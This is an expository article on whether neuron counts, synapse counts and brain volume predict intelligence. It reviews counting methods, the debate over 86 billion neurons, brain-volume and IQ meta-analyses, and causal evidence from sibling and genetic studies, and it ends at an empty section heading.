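# Brain Size, Synapse Counts and Intelligence

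## What is counted in a brain, and how much do people differ?

People often use the number of nerve cells in a brain, and the number of connections between them, as measures of intelligence. Textbooks explain human abilities partly by the size of the human brain. Writers on artificial intelligence compare the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in an artificial neural network with the number of connections in a human brain to guess when a machine will match a person. Both draw on the idea that having enough parts makes a brain or a machine intelligent. The idea has some support, because people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average, and artificial networks often improve as they grow. Whether quantity alone can produce intelligence is a harder question, and depends partly on what is counted, how reliable the counts are, and how much they vary among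 healthy people.

Brain volume, neuron count and synapse count all measure raw neural capacity, which is the amount of neural hardware regardless of how it is arranged or what it has learned. A woman who spends two years learning Japanese ends with about as many neurons as she had at the start, so by that measure her raw neural capacity has not changed.

### The parts of the brain

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, for example, sensory neurons carry a signal from the thigh muscle to the spinal cord, where it crosses synapses to the motor neurons that make the leg kick. The brain also contains glial cells, which support and insulate the neurons.

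The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain and is heavily involved in perception, language and reasoning. Some of the counts below cover the whole cerebral cortex, which consists of the neocortex and a few smaller, older regions such as the hippocampus. The cerebellum is a separate, tightly packed structure at the back of the head, underneath the large hemispheres. It is best known for controlling posture and movement, and people with damage to it often walk unsteadily.

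### IQ, general intelligence and correlation

An IQ is a test score on a scale where the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. A score of 115 is higher than about 84 percent of people's scores. The scale ranks people and has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, just as a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10.

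People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A child with a large vocabulary is also likely to be good at continuing a series of numbers or picturing a shape from another angle. Psychologists infer a common factor from this tendency and call it general intelligence, or *g*. It summarizes a pattern in test scores, but no one can tell from that pattern alone what in the brain produces it.

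A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of variance explained. If a brain measure had a correlation of 0.3 with IQ, it would account for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 percent, of the variance in IQ. People one standard deviation above average on that measure would score, on average, 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 IQ points above the mean, though more than a third of them would still score below 100.

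### Two ways of counting neurons

Nobody can count tens of billions of cells one at a time, so every cell count for a human brain is an estimate from samples. Sampling is difficult because neurons are packed far more densely in some regions than in others. Researchers deal with this in two main ways.

Stereology keeps the tissue intact and samples it in thin slices. Older methods worked from the flat outlines of cells in a slice, and as Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, explain, researchers then had to assume something about the shape and size of the cells. A large cell shows up in more slices than a small one, so a wrong assumption biases the total. Modern stereology does without the assumption. The researcher takes slices at regular intervals, places small windows at regular intervals on each slice, and focuses the microscope down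 through a known thickness of tissue in each window. A cell counts only at the point where it first comes into focus, so a large cell has no better chance of entering the count than a small one. The total then follows by division:

total = cells counted ÷ (fraction of slices × fraction of area × fraction of thickness)

Walløe and colleagues give their sampling fractions and counts for four brains. In one brain, they counted 325 neurons in a sample covering about 0.5 percent of the slices, 0.002 percent of the area of those slices and 38 percent of the thickness. Dividing 325 by the product of the three fractions gives about 8.6 billion neurons for one hemisphere, or 17 billion for both. Although they counted only a few hundred cells, the team put the sampling error at 4 or 5 percent per brain. Another version of the method multiplies the density of cells in the windows by the volume of the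 whole region, but the volume estimate can be wrong if the tissue shrinks during preparation.

The isotropic fractionator removes the unevenness by dissolving the tissue. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent, neuroscientists in Rio de Janeiro, introduced it in 2005. *The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) describes the procedure. The researcher hardens the brain in a fixative, cuts it into pieces and grinds each piece in a detergent solution. The detergent dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole, turning the piece into a liquid full of loose nuclei. A dye makes the nuclei glow blue under a fluorescence microscope. The researcher shakes the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, counts those in a few tiny samples and scales up to the full volume. For example, if the samples average 60 nuclei per ten-thousandth of a millilitre, a millilitre holds 600,000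 and a litre holds 600 million.

That gives the total number of cells of all kinds. To find the share that are neurons, the researcher adds an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells, and checks at least 500 nuclei for the antibody. If 40 percent have it, 40 percent of the total are neurons.

The method assumes that every cell has exactly one nucleus. It also misses the few types of neuron that lack NeuN, including Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellum, but these types are too rare to make much difference to the total. Two independent groups compared the fractionator with stereology and got similar results from both, according to Herculano-Houzel. The method dissolves the tissue, so researchers cannot later see where in a piece of brain the cells lay or how they were connected.

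### The figure of 86 billion

For decades, the standard estimate of the number of neurons in a human brain was 100 billion. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) traces the history of this figure and of the equally common belief that glial cells outnumber neurons by ten to one. Earlier estimates of the neuron count ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, and 100 billion became established in the literature around 1991 without a clear study behind it. The original evidence on glial cells had always pointed to a ratio of about one to one.

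The number that replaced it comes from *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009). The researchers used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in the brains of four Brazilian men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of causes unrelated to the brain and had shown no cognitive impairment. They found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion and a range of 78.8 to 95.4 billion.

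Most of those neurons are in the cerebellum. Azevedo and colleagues found 69 billion there, which is 80 percent of the total in 10 percent of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it, made up 82 percent of the mass but held only 16 billion neurons, or 19 percent. The remaining regions together held under 1 percent. So if someone proposes that a mind needs 86 billion neurons, four fifths of that number are in the cerebellum and only one fifth are in the cortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning and language.

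The mathematician Alain Goriely has challenged the 86 billion figure. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, which the journal *Brain* printed in 2025, leaves the counting method alone and asks what four brains can tell us about people in general. He uses the standard formula for a 95 percent confidence interval around a mean:

mean ± *t* × (standard deviation ÷ √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of brains, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For four brains, *t* is 3.182, so the margin is 3.182 × 8.1 ÷ 2, or about 13 billion. The data are therefore compatible with a true average for men anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

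Goriely also discusses five women aged 71 to 84, again without cognitive impairment, in whom Lent's group used the same method in 2013 and found an average of only 67 billion neurons. The interval for that average runs from about 61 to 73 billion, ending where the men's begins. Counts for all nine brains range from 62 to 95 billion. No explanation for the gap is fully convincing. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against the men's 1,509, and if neuron counts simply increased with weight, correcting for this would raise the women's average to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion, while the two heaviest had 62 and 63 billion. Goriely considers age, sex and undetected errors in the procedure as well, but finds no good evidence to settle the matter.

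Lent, also an author of the 2009 study, replied in the same journal with *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defends the estimate, stresses how hard this work is to do on postmortem human brains, and argues for cell markers that are specific and universal. He also urges scientists to use the number cautiously. The neuroscientist Christopher von Bartheld wrote a further reply. According to a blog post on the dispute, Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), von Bartheld grants that it would be absurd to say that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but thinks rough estimates and ranges are still useful.

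The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Goriely is right about the statistics, because the difficulty of the work explains the small sample but does not narrow the interval. His criticism does little to weaken 86 billion as an order-of-magnitude estimate. An error of 15 or 20 billion would not change a comparison between a human and a mouse, though it would make a comparison between two people unreliable.

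The total is also in doubt because stereology gives a higher count for the cerebellum. Walløe and colleagues cite a study of 19 men that found an average of 109 billion granule cells, the small neurons that make up most of the cerebellum. That is more neurons than Azevedo and colleagues found in the whole brain.

### How far people differ

Nine brains are too few to show how much healthy people vary. The best-known larger sample covers only the neocortex. *Neocortical neuron number in humans* (Pakkenberg and Gundersen, 1997) used stereology to estimate neuron numbers in a consecutive series of 94 brains from the general Danish population. Women averaged 19 billion neocortical neurons and men averaged 23 billion. Sex and age were the main determinants of the number, and body size itself had no influence. Both sexes lost about 10 percent of these neurons over the adult lifespan, or roughly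 one per second.

Individuals differed much more than the averages for men and women did. Walløe and colleagues, from the same Copenhagen research tradition, report that individual counts of neocortical neurons ran from 14.7 to 32.0 billion in brains the researchers classed as normal. The highest count was more than twice the lowest. Many women had more neurons than many men. Measurement error is unlikely to explain much of this spread if it was close to the 4 or 5 percent that the laboratory reported for its later counts.

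A newer study puts the averages in doubt. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, dissolved the cortex of 43 cognitively healthy Brazilians, 32 men and 11 women, aged 25 to 87. They found an average of 10.2 billion neurons, about half the Danish figure. Men averaged 10.3 billion and women 10.0 billion. The difference was not significant, but with only 11 women, the study could easily have missed a modest one. The number of neurons did not fall with age.

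Castro-Fonseca and colleagues left out the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus, because an earlier study had already covered it. This omission cannot explain the gap, because the region would need to hold more neurons than the rest of the cortex to bring the total up to the Danish average. The difference between stereology and the fractionator cannot explain it alone either, since Azevedo and colleagues used the fractionator and found 16 billion neurons in the cortex. Details of dissection and staining, the choice of brains and real differences between populations could all contribute, but nobody has shown how much each does.

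The amount of variation between people is roughly the same in the two large samples. Among the 43 Brazilian brains, the standard deviation was 1.7 billion cortical neurons. If the counts follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of people would have between 6.8 and 13.6 billion, again a twofold range. Absolute counts from different laboratories are a poor basis for comparison, but the conclusion that healthy adults can differ by a factor of two in cortical neurons holds whichever laboratory's average is right.

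### Counting synapses

Synapses are too small for the methods above, so researchers need an electron microscope to count them. They measure the number of synapses per unit volume, called synaptic density, in small blocks of tissue from different parts of the neocortex, then multiply it by the volume of the whole neocortex.

In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, Tang and colleagues (2001) estimated an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex of five young men. They also checked whether synapses disappear between death and preservation, which would make every count too low. In the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs, synapse density was 3.9 percent lower after a two-day delay, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

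The five totals had a coefficient of variation of 0.17, meaning their standard deviation was 17 percent of the average. About two thirds of the variance came from imprecision in the estimates, mainly because synaptic density differs from one small block to the next. If that share is accurate, the real variation among the five men was closer to 10 percent. However, five men of similar age are a weak basis for generalizing about people, and no synapse count covers a sample comparable to the 94 Danish brains.

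Most writers quote a slightly lower figure, about 150 trillion, from *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig, Marner and colleagues, 2003). Its abstract gives the sample for the glial cell count, six young and six elderly people, but not for the synapse count. Until there is evidence of a larger sample, it is safest to assume that the figure rests on about as few brains as the count by Tang and colleagues.

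Dividing 150 trillion synapses by 21 billion neurons, the midpoint of the Danish averages for women and men, gives an average of about 7,100 synapses per neuron. Dividing the 164 trillion synapses that Tang and colleagues found in men by the 23 billion neurons of the average Danish man gives about the same result. The familiar figure of 7,000 comes from this calculation. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in a database of biological quantities, uses round numbers for the same calculation, with 20 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses each.

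The average number of synapses per neuron is only as accurate as the neuron count used to calculate it. Replacing the Danish figure with Castro-Fonseca and colleagues' 10.2 billion neurons doubles the average to about 15,000. The total number of synapses stays the same, because Tang and colleagues calculated it from density and volume, without using a neuron count.

Synapse counts for the whole brain are much less certain. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, notes that people commonly quote anything from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, sometimes without a source. One popular calculation multiplies 7,000 synapses by 100 billion neurons to get 700 trillion. AI Impacts suspects an error in it, and the suspicion is reasonable because the calculation applies an average for the neocortex to the whole brain, where most neurons are granule cells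 of the cerebellum that receive only a handful of inputs each. When an author compares a computer with "the number of synapses in the brain", it is worth checking whether the number covers the neocortex or the whole brain, and whether it comes from an actual count.

### Three claims about counts and intelligence

People who say that intelligence depends on the number of neurons or synapses may mean quite different things. It helps to keep three claims apart:

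- **The threshold claim:** any system with at least some number of neurons or synapses is thereby intelligent. A sufficient count guarantees intelligence.
- **The minimum claim:** no system with fewer than some number of neurons or synapses can be intelligent. A sufficient count is necessary, but it may not be enough.
- **The proportional claim:** intelligence rises in proportion to the count, so that more neurons or synapses bring more intelligence.

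None of these claims follows from another. A novel needs some minimum number of letters, but a million letters in random order are not a novel, and a 900-page book is not necessarily better than a 300-page one. Similarly, a person can believe that a mind needs billions of neurons and still deny that having billions of neurons guarantees a mind.

A system that exceeds the threshold but is not intelligent refutes the threshold claim, at least for that threshold, and an intelligent system below the proposed minimum refutes the minimum claim. The proportional claim describes a trend, so single exceptions barely weaken it, and its critics need to show that the trend is absent or much weaker than claimed. Strict proportion would mean that twice the neurons bring twice the intelligence. IQ can't be used to test this because it has no true zero, so a doubled score doesn't mean doubled intelligence.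 Researchers using IQ can test only a looser version of the claim, that people with higher counts tend to have higher scores.

Walløe and colleagues report that a baby born at term has about 20 billion neocortical neurons, roughly the adult number, yet a newborn cannot talk, plan or solve a puzzle. If the threshold claim is about neocortical neurons and the abilities that IQ tests measure, newborns are a counterexample to any threshold that a typical adult would pass.

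A defender of the claim could count synapses, many of which form after birth, or restrict the claim to brains that have grown up and learned in the normal way. The restricted claim is defensible, but it is no longer a claim that the count is enough, because growth and learning are not quantities of neurons.

Disease also provides evidence, though it is less clear. Walløe and colleagues cite stereological studies in which people with severe dementia from Alzheimer's disease had a normal number of neocortical neurons, while people who had died of AIDS without dementia had significantly fewer than normal. The Alzheimer's result would count against the threshold claim, but Darwinian Conservatism notes that the 2013 study by Lent's group found a loss of neurons in women with dementia. The AIDS result suggests that any necessary minimum is some way below the usual human number. Disease can also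 damage the connections between neurons without killing them, and a neuron count would not reveal that.

Testing the proportional claim among people requires a cell count and a test score from the same person, and cell-count studies have not supplied both. The counts come from people who had died. For the Brazilian brains, researchers judged past mental health from interviews with relatives or others who had known the person. Such interviews can rule out dementia but cannot distinguish an IQ of 95 from one of 125. Studies of living people have been limited to what a scanner can measure, which for most of them has meant brain volume.

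## Do people with larger brains score higher on intelligence tests?

People with larger brains score slightly higher on average. The best estimates of the correlation between brain volume and IQ in healthy people are about 0.24, which means brain volume accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variance in scores. Researchers took three decades to arrive at that correlation, and some still think it is too low.

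### The brains of famous people

Before brain scanners, researchers comparing brain size with ability had to measure heads or examine brains after death. In the nineteenth century, the French anatomist Paul Broca observed that skilled workers and people prominent in their fields had larger brains than others, as *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* (2017) recounts. According to *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* (2020), Broca also believed that Europeans had larger brains than Africans, and such ideas influenced both scientists and politicians. That history is one reason the subject remains sensitive.

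Anatomists also weighed the brains of celebrated people. The brain of the Russian novelist Ivan Turgenev weighed about 2,000 grams. Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, had a brain of only about 1,000 grams. Albert Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, less than the average for a man.

Turgenev's large brain and France's small one tell us little about people in general. None of the three men left an IQ score. Brains shrink in old age, and France died at 80, Turgenev at 64. Weights also depend on whether the anatomist drained the fluid and removed the membranes. Even with perfect measurements, three hand-picked men could not show a trend as weak as the one researchers later found with brain scans. France's brain is still evidence against the idea that a great writer needs a heavy one.

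### From 0.51 to 0.24

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) let researchers measure the brains of living people, who could also take IQ tests. The psychologist Lee Willerman and colleagues published the first such study in 1991. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) reports that they found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students. That would mean brain volume accounted for about a quarter of the variance in IQ. With only 40 people, however, the usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.71, so the result was compatible with a correlation as weak as today's estimate.

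Later researchers combined many small studies in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to larger samples. Gignac, Vernon and Wickett published one in 2003, and Michael McDaniel published a larger one in 2005. The psychologist Jakob Pietschnig led two more, *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) and *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022). Gignac and Bates reanalysed part of the 2015 data in *Brain volume and intelligence* (2017).

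| Year | Study | People | Correlation | Corrected for narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Willerman and colleagues | 40 | 0.51 | – |
| 2003 | Gignac, Vernon and Wickett | 858 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 2005 | McDaniel | 1,530 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 2015 | Pietschnig and colleagues | 6,778 | 0.24 | – |
| 2017 | Gignac and Bates | 2,305 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2022 | Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy people | 23,403 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

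The last column adjusts for samples whose IQ scores vary less than those of the whole population. McDaniel's widely quoted 0.33 is an adjusted figure, so the later 0.24 should be compared with his unadjusted 0.29. The estimate did fall, but by 0.05 rather than 0.09.

Published studies overestimate the correlation between brain size and intelligence test scores, largely because of selective publication. In a study of 40 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.24, a study that small can reach significance only by overestimating it, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. For the 2015 analysis, Pietschnig's team asked researchers for correlations they had never reported. The published correlations averaged 0.30 and the unpublished ones 0.17.

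The 2015 analysis also included patients with various disorders, which could have lowered the average, but its healthy samples alone gave 0.24 too.

### Hundreds of ways to average the same studies

Two competent teams can get different answers from the same studies, because each has to decide which samples to include and how to combine them. In 2022, Pietschnig and colleagues addressed this by repeating their analysis with every combination of choices they considered defensible. They had 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people, and they registered their plan before starting.

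The team could select samples by age (adults, children and adolescents, or both), health (healthy people, patients, or both) and quality of the IQ test (excellent, lesser, or both). These three choices, with three options each, give 27 possible selections. The team could also express each correlation in four ways and average the correlations in four ways, which gives 16 methods. Applying all 16 methods to all 27 selections gives 432 analyses.

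The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and most were in the 0.20s. The highest and lowest values were also the least precise, because they came from small subsets of the data. The team also drew 100,000 random subsets of the healthy samples and averaged each one. Half of those averages fell between 0.24 and 0.26. The result did not depend on any single study or small group of studies.

Publication bias may still inflate the average. Results from small studies should scatter evenly around the true correlation, but few small studies reported low correlations. One statistical method estimated that 20 such studies were missing, and adding estimated results for them lowered the correlation to 0.21. Another method estimated that 44 were missing and gave a correlation of 0.20. Methods based on the pattern of significance levels indicated less bias and gave correlations from 0.22 to 0.26.

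Pietschnig and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that their estimates are an upper limit on the true correlation, because one of their choices lowered the average. They entered a correlation as zero when a paper reported only that it was not significant and the paper's authors did not supply the number. This applied to 30 of their 454 results. If the true correlation is positive, most of those 30 were probably small positive numbers.

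### The case for 0.40

Gignac and Bates think that 0.24 understates the link because it comes from unsuitable samples and poor tests. They kept only healthy adults, which left 32 samples and an average of 0.27. They then corrected for narrow ranges of IQ. University students, for example, have usually passed examinations to get in, so their scores vary less than those of the general population, and this hides part of any correlation. The correction is:

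corrected *r* = *ru* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

Here *u* is the standard deviation of the population divided by that of the sample. If a group of students has a standard deviation of 12 instead of 15, *u* is 1.25, and an observed correlation of 0.24 becomes about 0.30. Across the 32 samples, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.30.

Gignac and Bates's main argument is about the quality of the tests. A short test measures general intelligence imprecisely, which weakens the measured correlation with brain size. They graded each study by how many tests it used, how many kinds of ability the tests covered and how long they took. An excellent assessment had at least nine tests of three or more kinds of ability and lasted 40 minutes or longer. A single test of visual puzzles, however well designed, counted only as fair. The corrected correlations were 0.21 for fair assessments,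 0.32 for good ones and 0.39 for excellent ones. Gignac and Bates therefore put the real correlation at about 0.40, which would mean that brain size accounts for 16 percent of the variance in intelligence.

They also checked whether researchers had produced the link by trying different analyses until one was significant. That practice tends to yield p-values just under the significance threshold. Most of the significant results had p-values well below it, which suggests that the effect is real.

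Pietschnig and colleagues replied in 2022 that none of their 432 analyses reached a correlation of 0.40. When they applied Gignac and Bates's choices to the larger set of studies, they got 0.34. Their highest result, 0.37, came from children and adolescents, whom Gignac and Bates had excluded. They also objected to the bias check because it included unpublished results and used methods that are poor at detecting inflated findings from small studies.

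The two teams disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. The estimate of 0.39 comes from 565 people, and its confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.46 includes 0.34. Before any correction, Pietschnig's team also found a higher correlation with excellent tests (0.31) than with good ones (0.19). But seven samples with merely fair tests averaged 0.33, so the correlation did not show the steady rise with test quality that would follow from Gignac and Bates's argument.

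Much of the dispute over the size of the correlation is about whether it should describe IQ test scores or general intelligence itself. Brain volume correlates with scores on a typical IQ test at about 0.24. Its correlation with general intelligence, if that could be measured without error, would be higher, probably around 0.3. In both cases, brain volume accounts for roughly 10 percent of the variance or less.

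### Large studies from the UK Biobank

A single large study with a fixed analysis plan avoids many of the problems of combining small ones. Nave and colleagues published their plan in advance, so they could not drop a disappointing result. They used brain scans and test scores from 13,608 people in the UK Biobank, a health research project that recruited about half a million British volunteers aged 40 to 69 and later began scanning some of their brains.

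Other differences between people could create a misleading link between brain size and test scores. Taller people have larger brains and score slightly higher. People from one part of the country may have slightly larger brains for genetic reasons and higher scores because of better schools. The team therefore adjusted statistically for sex, age and height, and used 40 summary measures of each person's DNA to adjust for ancestry.

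The correlation was 0.19 after adjusting for ancestry and 0.21 without that adjustment. Adjusting for neighbourhood deprivation and place of birth instead also gave 0.19. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with about 2 more IQ points. Gray matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons and most of their synapses, contributed more than white matter, which consists mainly of long insulated fibres.

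The intelligence test was crude. Volunteers had two minutes to answer up to 13 questions, and when they took the test again, their two scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of this reliability estimates what a perfectly consistent test would show:

0.19 ÷ √0.60 ≈ 0.25

That is almost exactly the figure from the meta-analyses. Nave and colleagues also combined four tests into a broader measure of general intelligence for 7,511 of the volunteers. This improved the assessment from poor to good by Gignac and Bates's grading, but the correlation barely changed, at 0.18 or 0.21 depending on how the team combined the tests. This is some evidence against a correlation of 0.40, although two of the added tests were even less consistent than the original one.

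Another UK Biobank study, by Simon Cox and colleagues in 2019, used scores from four tests. Pietschnig and colleagues list its correlations as 0.21 in 3,900 men and 0.26 in 4,192 women. The agreement with Nave's team is reassuring, but the two studies are not independent because they drew on the same pool of volunteers. Those volunteers were better off than the average Briton, and in Nave's sample all were over 40 and nearly all were white.

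### What a correlation of 0.24 means for two people

Suppose that one woman has a brain of average size for a woman and another has a brain one standard deviation larger. With a correlation of 0.24, the expected difference in their IQs is:

0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points

Their actual scores could be far from what their brains predict. Among people with brains of exactly the same size, IQ still has a standard deviation of:

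15 × √(1 − 0.24²) ≈ 14.6 points

In the whole population, the standard deviation is 15. Knowing someone's brain size therefore removes very little of the uncertainty about that person's score.

If scores follow a bell curve, the woman with the larger brain would score higher about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The gap between two people's scores varies more than either score does, with a standard deviation of 14.6 × √2, or about 20.6 points. The expected gap of 3.6 points is only 0.17 of that standard deviation.

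By the same calculation, people with an IQ of 130 would on average have brains about half a standard deviation larger than normal, but about 31 percent of them would have brains smaller than average. A light brain like Einstein's is therefore not very surprising, even if the link between size and intelligence is real.

A weak correlation can still matter for large groups. If the average brain in a population grew by one standard deviation, and the growth itself raised scores, the average IQ would rise by 3.6 points. But a correlation does not establish that larger brains cause higher scores.

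### Does a larger brain cause a higher score?

A child from a wealthy home may eat better and attend a better school. Better food could help the brain grow and better teaching could raise the child's test score, so brain size and IQ could be correlated even if neither affected the other.

Comparing siblings removes many explanations of this kind, because siblings usually share their parents, home and neighbourhood. If brain size matters, the sibling with the larger brain should tend to score higher. Early studies with fewer than 100 people found no such tendency, but studies that small would often miss a weak effect. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) studied 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study. Within families, they found a correlation of 0.18 between brain volume and intelligence after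 correcting for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people from Minnesota, they measured head circumference instead and found a correlation of 0.19.

The sibling comparison also rules out marriage patterns as the explanation for the link. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large heads, their children would inherit genes for both, and the two traits would become linked in the population even if neither affected the other. But each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so a brother who inherits more of the genes for a large head is no more likely than his sister to inherit unrelated genes for high intelligence. Such marriages would therefore not make the sibling with the larger brain tend to score higher.

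Comparing siblings could still mislead us about whether brain size affects intelligence. One sibling, but not the other, may have had a serious infection in infancy that harmed both brain growth and learning. Intelligence might also affect brain size, if mental activity changes the brain.

Genetic studies can help separate these possibilities, because a causal effect of brain size should produce a lopsided pattern. Lee and Morris (2025) explain in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* that if a larger brain raises intelligence, every genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence at least a little. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could act in some other way, for example by changing how synapses adjust during learning.

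Researchers initially found that people with larger brains do score higher on intelligence tests. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (2020) used scans and head measurements from 47,316 people. Lee and Morris report that the 24 genetic variants it linked most strongly to brain volume all affected intelligence in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, the chance of all 24 matching would be about one in 17 million. Among 243 variants linked to intelligence, only 151 (62 percent) affected brain volume in the same direction.

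Lee and Morris call the link "probably causal", but they caution that the perfect match weakened when larger studies identified more variants for brain size. They suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in critical regions. That would support the view that neuron counts matter, but the existing cell counts are not paired with IQ scores.

A related method, Mendelian randomization, uses genetic variants to estimate the size of an effect. Parents pass on their variants at random, so inheritance works somewhat like a medical trial that randomly assigns people to treatments. Suppose a variant enlarges the brain by 0.02 standard deviations and raises test scores by 0.003 standard deviations. Dividing the second number by the first gives an estimated effect of 0.15 standard deviations of intelligence per standard deviation of brain size. Researchers combine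 such estimates from many variants.

*Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the surface area of the cortex, which accounts for most of the link between brain volume and intelligence. The study estimated the effect of area on intelligence at 0.13 and the effect of intelligence on area at 0.31, though the second estimate is much less certain.

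The method fails if a variant affects brain size and intelligence by separate routes. A gene that helps neurons to develop could easily do both, and the estimated effect of brain size would then include the gene's separate effect on intelligence. Inconsistent estimates from different variants suggest this problem. Effects in both directions could be real, since intelligent people may stay in education longer or look after their health better, but they could also come from genes with several functions.

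*Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* (2021) reports that genetic variants for a larger head in infancy are associated with higher scores on intelligence tests, whereas variants for birth weight and length are not. Education cannot have enlarged an infant's head, so this finding makes it less likely that the whole link between brain size and intelligence comes from intelligence changing the brain.

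In *Cognitive ability in childhood predicts adolescent structural and functional brain development* (2026), children with higher early ability lost brain volume and cortical area faster during adolescence. The study did not establish why, but the faster decrease may follow a longer period of growth. A brain can lose volume during normal development while the person's abilities improve.

The evidence favours a modest causal effect. The sibling result of 0.18, or 2.7 IQ points for each standard deviation of brain volume, is a reasonable guide to its size, though part of that may come from other influences that differ between siblings.

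### Men's larger brains

Men have larger brains than women on average, but they do not have higher overall IQs. In Nave and colleagues' sample, the correlation between being male and brain volume was 0.62, which corresponds to a gap of about one and a half standard deviations. If the relationship between brain volume and IQ within each sex also held between the sexes, men would average about 5 IQ points more than women. But Nave's team found only small differences between men and women on every test.

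Among the 11,289 UK Biobank volunteers in Chou and colleagues' study, the men's cortical area was 1.27 standard deviations larger than the women's. On the 13-question test, the men averaged 6.94 correct answers and the women 6.71, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or less than 2 points on the IQ scale. This small difference may not hold for people in general, since the volunteers were not a random sample and the questions covered only verbal and numerical reasoning.

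Men and women get equal overall scores on standard IQ tests partly because the designers have traditionally balanced or removed questions that strongly favour one sex. These scores are therefore weaker evidence about the link between brain size and intelligence than they seem. However, the sex difference in scores on the UK Biobank tests was also much smaller than the sex difference in brain size.

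Brain size predicts intelligence test scores within each sex. In their 2022 analysis, Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 among both healthy men and healthy women. This correlation cannot predict a difference in scores between men and women if the sexes also differ in other ways that affect scores.

Women's cortex is slightly thicker on average, by 0.27 standard deviations in Chou and colleagues' data, and Nave's team suggests that features like this may compensate for a smaller brain volume. There is little evidence for this. Chou and colleagues found only a very weak link between average thickness and test scores, and no sign that thickness affects intelligence. *Intelligence and cortical morphometry* (Lewis, Imani and Tohka, 2024) found that adding cortical thickness to brain volume did not reliably improve predictions of IQ.

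Another possibility is that men's extra volume contains few extra neurons. The Brazilian study found nearly equal numbers in men and women, which would help explain their equal scores. But if the Danish figures are right, women achieve the same scores with 17 percent fewer neocortical neurons, and something important besides the number of neurons affects intelligence. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, nobody can say which explanation is correct.

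### Abnormally large brains

People with megalencephaly have brains much larger than normal for their age and sex, often by more than two standard deviations. The condition differs from hydrocephalus, in which excess fluid can enlarge the head without adding brain tissue. Some people with megalencephaly are healthy and come from families with large heads, but many others have epilepsy, delayed development or intellectual disability.

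This is the opposite of what the trend among healthy people would predict. A brain three standard deviations above average would go with an IQ of about 111 if the trend continued that far. But among Nave and colleagues' volunteers, the link between brain volume and test scores seemed weaker or even absent at both extremes of brain size. That pattern is uncertain because few people have brains that large or small.

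The cause of the extra size explains much of the contrast. In some people, a mutation makes cells in the developing brain divide too often or grow too large. The cells may then settle in the wrong layers of the cortex and form faulty connections, which can cause seizures. Certain inherited diseases enlarge the brain without adding healthy neurons. In these diseases, the brain swells because cells cannot break down a substance that builds up inside them or damages the surrounding tissue.

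Hospital records exaggerate the link between large brains and problems such as seizures, because a child with seizures is likely to have a brain scan, while a healthy child with an equally large brain may never see a neurologist. We therefore cannot use these records to estimate how an unusually large brain affects the average person who has one.

Even so, the patients are clear counterexamples to a threshold based on volume, since some have far more brain tissue than the average adult and still cannot live independently. They are weaker evidence against a threshold based on neurons or synapses, because volume scans don't show how many of either the extra tissue contains.

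## Do people with more synapses score higher on intelligence tests?

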